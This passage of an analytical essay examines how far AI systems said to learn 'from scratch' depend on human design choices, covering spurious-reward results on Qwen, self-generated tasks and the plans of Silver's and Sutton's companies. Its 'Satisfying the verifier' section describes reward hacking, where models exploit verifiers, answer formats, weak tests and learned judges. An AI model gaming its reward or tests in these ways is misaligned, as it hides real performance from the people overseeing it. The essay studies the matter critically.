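Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that memorization explained Qwen's gains. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases and answered 53.6 percent of the unfinished problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On LiveMathBench, a test released after Qwen2.5, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2 percent correctly. It had evidently seen many of the MATH-500 questions during pretraining.

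They then generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps, which no model could have memorized. The answers often had long decimals, so an all-or-nothing reward would hardly ever have been positive. Wu and colleagues instead gave partial credit for an answer a when the correct one was b:

r = 1 − 0.5 min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

The full formula adds a tiny number to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. An answer of 10.4 when the correct one is 10 earns 0.78 points. With this reward, Qwen improved steadily. Random rewards did not reliably improve it, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

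Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards helped Qwen recall answers it had memorized. Their evidence that Qwen knew the test questions is strong, but their experiment with new arithmetic problems doesn't rule out the other explanation, Qwen's habit of writing Python code that nobody runs. Writing such code may help organize a word problem but helps little with a long calculation, so both explanations predict that random rewards will fail on the new problems.

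Results from Shao and colleagues also suggest that familiarity with the questions mattered. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions people wrote after the models' training data ended, rewards that didn't use correct answers changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

The input format also accounts for some of the gain. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 69.0 percent on MATH-500 when given only the question. In tests by Shao and colleagues, the model scored 49.4 percent with Qwen's default prompt, and training with random rewards raised its score to 70.8 percent. Much of this improvement may have made up for a prompt that lowered the starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the same team, reports that an irrelevant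 prompt improved the model's MATH-500 result by 19.4 percent over the default one.

One reply to the memorization argument, *Mirage or Method?* (2025), reports that Llama can also benefit from meaningless rewards, but only on two of the task types tested. It attributes the conflicting results to how well a model's existing abilities match the task. If that is right, Qwen is unusual only in how well its abilities match mathematics tests.

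*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studied the effects of random rewards using training questions from outside the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. It found that clipping mainly changed how varied the model's choices were. This choice of training questions doesn't fully answer Wu and colleagues, because they audited the test questions.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorization account and traces the memorization to particular layers of the network. But it counts every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, including any that the model had learned to solve by a better method.

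These explanations are compatible, since clipping could strengthen both a memorized answer and a habit of writing code. Under either explanation, a reader judging a claim can check whether the new method was tested on several families of models and compared with a meaningless reward as a control, as the conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends.

### Tasks that the model invents

R1-Zero still needed tens of thousands of questions from people. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed these too in *Absolute Zero*, where a model writes its own tasks, solves them and learns from both activities. They describe this as training without any external data, although their algorithm starts with a pretrained language model.

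Every task concerns a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 1, so an input of 3 gives 7. The model can face three kinds of task:

- predict the output, given the program and the 3
- find an input that works, given the program and the 7
- write the program, given a short description and pairs such as 1 and 3, or 2 and 5

A code executor runs the programs to find the correct output and check the model's answers. When the task is to write a program from example input-output pairs, the executor also tests it on pairs the model hasn't seen, so a program that only lists memorized cases won't pass.

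The model earns a reward for writing tasks of suitable difficulty. It attempts each new task several times, and if s is the share of successful attempts, the reward for the task is

1 − s, if s is between 0 and 1

0, if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails

The formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the model can only just solve, although Zhao and colleagues say they want tasks of moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, a task solved once gets a reward of 0.875, and a task solved twice gets 0.75.

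The model generates the programs, the inputs and the descriptions. People chose the programming language, the three kinds of task, the difficulty formula and the checks for each program. A program must run without errors and use no banned software packages. It must also give the same output twice in a row, which excludes most programs that use randomness. The engineers wrote the instructions for each role, including a request to make new tasks different from earlier ones. They also supplied one example program, which returns its input unchanged, but report that the model could have started without it.

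The table shows average scores on programming and mathematics tests before and after this training.

| Base model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 |

The 7B Coder model, already specialized in programming, scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on questions people had selected. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all its training tasks were about code. This is an impressive result for invented tasks, but the mathematics tests included MATH-500, where Qwen2.5-Math gained 21 points from random rewards. A run with random rewards would show how much the invented tasks contributed. Llama gained 3.2 points from the invented tasks, compared with 4.5 from selected mathematics questions.

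R-Zero, also from 2025, divides the work between a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. *LongZero* (2026) contrasts R-Zero with Absolute Zero, which uses code execution for checking. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes R-Zero's two roles as improving together "from scratch". Here, the phrase includes starting from a pretrained language model.

### Building environments for agents

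Researchers have since applied invented tasks to more complicated settings, such as agents that use tools. The environment for these agents consists of the tools, the tasks and the program that scores the result. *Dr. Zero* argues that earlier methods need too much computing power when agents search several times before answering, and do poorly on general questions because their tasks lack variety. In its own system, one part writes questions to train a search agent, and learns from the agent's results to make them difficult but still checkable.

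*MM-Zero* (2026) extends the method to models that handle images. One role proposes an image and questions about it, another writes code to draw the image, and a third answers the questions. The system needs no existing images, but its designers chose the three roles and the use of code for drawing. The training images can only show what the model can draw with code.

By October 2026, *LongZero* had applied the term "zero data" to training models to reason over long texts, and traced the idea to AlphaGo Zero. Like AlphaGo Zero, the system creates its own tasks, but it does not start from random weights.

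Some of R1's training tasks came from real reports of software bugs. The model received the report, the faulty code and a set of tests, and had to make all the tests pass. The tests acted as the verifier and were a proxy for a working program, just as hitting targets in CoastRunners was a proxy for finishing the race. If the tests miss part of the bug, a partial fix earns the full reward.

### Satisfying the verifier

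Shao and colleagues documented how a verifier can determine what a model learns. They rewarded any answer containing the word "python", whether or not it was correct. Within 20 training steps, more than 99 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers used code. Its mathematics scores also rose, because it was good at reasoning with code. Most other models improved little. Someone who saw only Qwen's scores might think the reward had measured mathematical ability.

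Ordinary verifiers have similar weaknesses. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses will include at least one correct answer 99 percent of the time, and GRPO will then reinforce the reasoning that preceded it, however poor. Over many questions these accidents should partly cancel out, but the verifier still rewards a lucky guess as much as a real solution. When Wu and colleagues tested Llama on AIME 2025, it got one problem right, through faulty reasoning.

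Format can also affect what a verifier counts as correct. A program that looks for an answer in a box will reject a correct answer written elsewhere, so a model can raise its score just by learning to use one. This may account for much of the 13.8 points that Qwen gained from the format reward. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) investigates how much of the improvement on unfamiliar kinds of questions comes from answer format. It describes an extra step in Qwen2.5-Math's scoring software for multiple-choice questions, which searches the rest of the text for a letter from A to E if there isn't one in the expected place. Scores can therefore depend on whether a researcher's copy of the software includes that step.

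When a learned judge replaces the rules, models can learn to exploit the judge. DeepSeek's engineers had seen this happen with neural networks, so they used none to score R1-Zero's reasoning. For R1, they used networks trained to judge helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second reinforcement learning stage. They found that training for longer on this reward could lead the model to exploit it.

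*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. On some tasks, training that rewarded only correct answers made the reasoning less important. But on the hardest level of a set of competition problems, the paper's measure of causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51, and accuracy rose from 11 to 56 percent. The researchers suggest that the model needed better reasoning to solve these problems. The same reward rule can therefore make reasoning more or less important to the answer, depending on which questions people choose for training.

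## Which human choices count against the claim

Every system described so far depends on many human design choices. If all of them counted against the claim, no system could be said to have learned from scratch, and the phrase would be useless. Four questions help a reader decide which choices matter for a particular claim.

### Four questions about a design choice

A design choice counts as domain knowledge if engineers would have to replace it for another task, a test Silver and colleagues applied to AlphaGo Zero. Dreamer's crafting commands and its 12 rewarded items would be useless outside Minecraft, so they count against a claim that the agent had no domain knowledge. Its learning settings don't count against that claim, because they also worked for many other tasks.

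Which human choices count against the claim depends on how different the new task is from the original one. When Hessel and colleagues moved their agents from Atari to simulated control tasks, they had to reinterpret the network's outputs, which had determined the probability of each joystick input, as the mean and variance of a continuous action. Moving between two Atari games would not require this change. A failure on a new task can also be hard to interpret, because either the built-in assumptions or the learning algorithm may be at fault.

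A human choice can change which policy is best, or only how fast the agent finds it. Rewarding the bicycle agent for moving toward its goal made riding in circles the best policy, which a potential-based reward would not have done. But a choice that only speeds up learning can still supply most of the solution, as Klassen's ideal potential does.

Whether a design choice counts against a claim can depend on whether the system could rely on the same help where people want to use it. Go-Explore restores saved states, which is possible in a simulator but not for a robot learning in someone's kitchen. This counts against a claim that the method could learn in the real world, but not against a claim that the finished network plays well. The same test applies to training on many copies of an environment at once. Hessel and colleagues used 16 copies and acknowledge that this isn't always feasible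 in real applications, although a group of robots might do it.

A human choice counts against the claim if people made it after seeing results on the same task. Mnih and colleagues shortened DQN's action repeat in Space Invaders after noticing that the lasers had disappeared. The correction was small, but it came from people watching the game, not from the agent's learning. Inherited settings are harder to judge because, as Hessel and colleagues point out, researchers often reuse settings from earlier work without knowing how much data or time went into finding them. A team can truthfully report that it did no tuning and still benefit from years of other people's tuning on the same games.

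### When the answers disagree

Reward clipping passes the first test within Atari, because DQN used the same clipping rule for every game. It fails the second because it can change the best policy, as it did in the one-throw version of Bowling. KataGo's ladder calculation fails the first test, since it would be useless in chess, but passes the second because it doesn't change which Go move is best.

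| | Best policy stays the same | Best policy can change |
|---|---|---|
| Works unchanged on similar tasks | PopArt's rescaling of learning targets | Clipping of Atari rewards |
| Needs replacing for another game | KataGo's ladder calculation | OpenAI Five's rewards for gold and towers |

Which answer matters depends on the developers' claim. The ladder calculation contradicts a claim that the program had no knowledge of the particular game, but clipping doesn't. Clipping counts against a claim that the program learned to maximize the game's score. The number of failed tests therefore doesn't measure how much humans helped. Answering these questions also isn't enough to measure how much a choice contributed, which takes an experiment like Wu's.

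### Sutton and Brooks on built-in knowledge

Whether engineers should try to remove such choices is a separate dispute. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks they should. In *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), he argues that general methods perform better in the long run because computing keeps getting cheaper. He writes that building in human knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off. The knowledge can even get in the way, because it complicates methods and takes up time that researchers could have spent on methods that improve with more computing power.

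His evidence is historical. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in an understanding of chess. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, programs with knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In Go and computer vision, too, methods that relied more on computation overtook those built on human knowledge.

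Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. Marcus had counted AlphaGo Zero's tree search as built-in structure, but for Sutton it is the kind of thing people should build in. He thinks they should leave out simple ideas about space, objects and symmetries, among other things. By that standard, AlphaGo Zero's training on rotated and reflected boards was a mistake. Convolution is harder to classify, because it also builds in an idea about space, but Sutton mentions it as one of the few notions that successful vision networks still use.

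The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He begins by pointing out that people designed convolutional networks to recognize an object anywhere in an image. He argues that making a network learn this for itself would take many orders of magnitude more computation. More broadly, he argues that people have moved from writing down facts to designing the network, assembling and labeling the training data, and choosing how to train. He calls leaving out this work "sleight of hand" and wants researchers to compare the total cost of each solution.

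Several experiments support Brooks's account of where the human work went. AlphaGo Zero gained strength from a better network design, and CoinRun agents pursued a moved coin more reliably after researchers changed a few of the training levels. The researchers had put the knowledge that the coin mattered more than the right-hand wall into the levels instead of the program.

The amount of human work in a system is different from the amount of task-specific knowledge in it. AlphaGo Zero's residual network, for example, took a lot of human ingenuity but contained no facts about Go. For judging claims about domain knowledge, Brooks therefore goes too far in treating the assembly of training data as building in knowledge just as much as programming it directly.

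They also disagree about computing. In Wu's experiments, KataGo's Go-specific components sped up training by a factor of about 2.6. If chips double in computing power every year, they make up for that factor in 1.4 years, so leaving the components out would soon matter little. Brooks reports that some computer architects saw the doubling time heading toward 20 years. At that rate, chips would need about 28 years to make up the difference. Developers can also make it up by buying more chips or finding better algorithms.

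KataGo is also a counterexample to the strongest part of Sutton's argument. Its Go knowledge evidently didn't stop it from improving with much more training, although a program without that knowledge might have done as well with the same computing power.

Hessel and colleagues recommend removing the standard hand-made settings from Atari research, because learned replacements are competitive and the settings may hide weaknesses in the algorithms. They don't conclude that all built-in assumptions are bad. People seem to be born with some that help them learn efficiently, and Hessel and colleagues leave open which ones a machine would need.

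### An era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, joined Sutton in applying this argument to language models. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect future agents to learn mainly from data they generate by acting in the world. The essay is a proposal and reports no experiments. It allows for human data. One of its main examples is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and then generated 100 million more.

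The proposal would change several items in the inventory. Agents would learn from one continuous stream lasting months or years instead of short episodes, so there would be no regular termination signals to learn from. They would act through computer interfaces, code and laboratory instruments as well as conversation.

The largest change is to the reward. Developers often train language models on people's opinions of an answer, given before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent trained this way can't discover strategies that its judges fail to appreciate. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure consequences. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward would come from someone who ate the cake and said how it tasted, rather than from an expert who only read the recipe. Other grounded rewards include exam results, heart rate and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air.

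Somebody still has to decide which measurements matter. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could combine them into a reward based on the user's stated goal, and adjust the combination when the user is dissatisfied. Suppose a fitness assistant earns 0.5 points for every thousand steps its user walks and 1 point for every hour the user sleeps. A late walk of 4,000 steps that shortens the user's sleep by an hour and a half earns 2 points and loses 1.5, so the assistant recommends it. If the user complains of exhaustion and the network halves the weight on steps, the same walk loses half a point overall.

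This scheme needs much less human input than judging every answer, but it still depends on the user for the goal and the complaints, and on engineers for the measurements and the network that combines them. A grounded reward can also be the wrong one, as the score in CoastRunners was. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that correcting rewards by trial and error doesn't guarantee the agent will do what people want.

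Learning in the real world is also slow. Silver and Sutton note that an agent has to wait for the results of its actions, as in a drug trial, and they think this could slow AI's self-improvement. Most of the systems in the earlier sections could run many copies of their environment at once, as Dreamer did with 64 copies of Minecraft. An assistant that learns from its user's life can't do this.

### What Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab plan

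Silver and Sutton now each have a company. Silver's London-based company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). In an interview for WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver compared human data to a fossil fuel that had provided "an amazing shortcut", and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel.

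The plan goes further than the 2025 essay. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describe a "superlearner" that would discover everything from motor skills to new science without pretraining or imitation. It would learn from its own actions "in a world built to teach it", but they don't explain who would build this world or what it would contain.

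Huang and Lin cite AlphaGo Zero as evidence and credit the removal of human pretraining with raising the program's Elo rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. But most of that improvement didn't depend on removing human data, because AlphaGo Master, which started from human games, had already achieved it. The rules of Go also gave AlphaGo Zero a perfect simulator and an exact definition of winning, and nobody has an equivalent for science as a whole.

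Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. Both had been at Keen Technologies, game developer John Carmack's company, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) and other reports. They aim to build a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning while it runs on 20 watts. Brooks had used the same figure against Sutton in 2019, when he compared the 20 watts a human brain uses with the 2,500 watts a self-driving car needed for computation.

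Oak Lab's founders are more skeptical of simulators. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its approximations. This seems hard to reconcile with a world built for teaching, although Ineffable could answer that its world doesn't need to copy the real one.

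Sutton described the technical plan in a talk in Shanghai that month. He wants an agent to develop as a baby does, using only actions, observations and reward, according to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, a Chinese news report on the talk (胡, 2026). The agent would have to discover even three-dimensional space and the laws of physics. It would still have a world model, but not a low-level simulation of physics. Sutton's example of a question the model should answer is whether taking a particular job would make a person happy.

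The design is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a skill that lasts for many steps, such as walking to a door. For each relevant feature of its situation, the agent would set itself the goal of bringing that feature about and learn an option that does so. It would then plan with options instead of single actions. People wrote the soccer defender's skills by hand and chose Dreamer's milestones. An OaK agent would choose its own intermediate goals, but its reward would still come from outside the agent.

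Neither company's statements show that its plans work. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that Ineffable had no product. Sutton said in his talk that OaK could not yet be built and that general AI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years.

### What people would still have to supply

If both plans worked as described, the inventory would be shorter, but most of its headings would remain.

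| Design choice | What the plans would change | What people would still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Human examples | Ineffable would use none | Perhaps nothing |
| Observations and actions | Agents would use richer connections to the world | Sensors, controls and software access |
| Reward | Measured consequences would replace opinions | The goal and the choice of measurements |
| Intermediate goals | OaK agents would set their own | The method for generating them |
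| Environment | Ineffable would build one for learning, while Oak Lab emphasizes the real world's complexity | The artificial world, or a place in the real one |
| Learning method | Learning would continue during use | The network, the update rule and their settings |

Machines could make some of the choices in the last row, as an automated search did when it found the update rule Disco57. Junhyuk Oh, the paper's first author, now runs reinforcement learning at Ineffable, according to Kahn. But that search trained many agents in many environments, and ordinary tuning also requires repeated runs. Engineers get only one run from an agent that learns from a single stream of real-world experience, so they would have to choose its settings beforehand, probably in simulators, or design the agent to adjust them itself.

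For Ineffable, the artificial world would be the most important thing to examine. A program could learn in it without any human examples and still depend on people who arranged its problems in a helpful order or rewarded each step toward a known discovery. To judge a future claim that such a program had worked out physics for itself, a reader would need to know what the world contained, what the program was rewarded for, and how many earlier versions of the world the engineers had tried.
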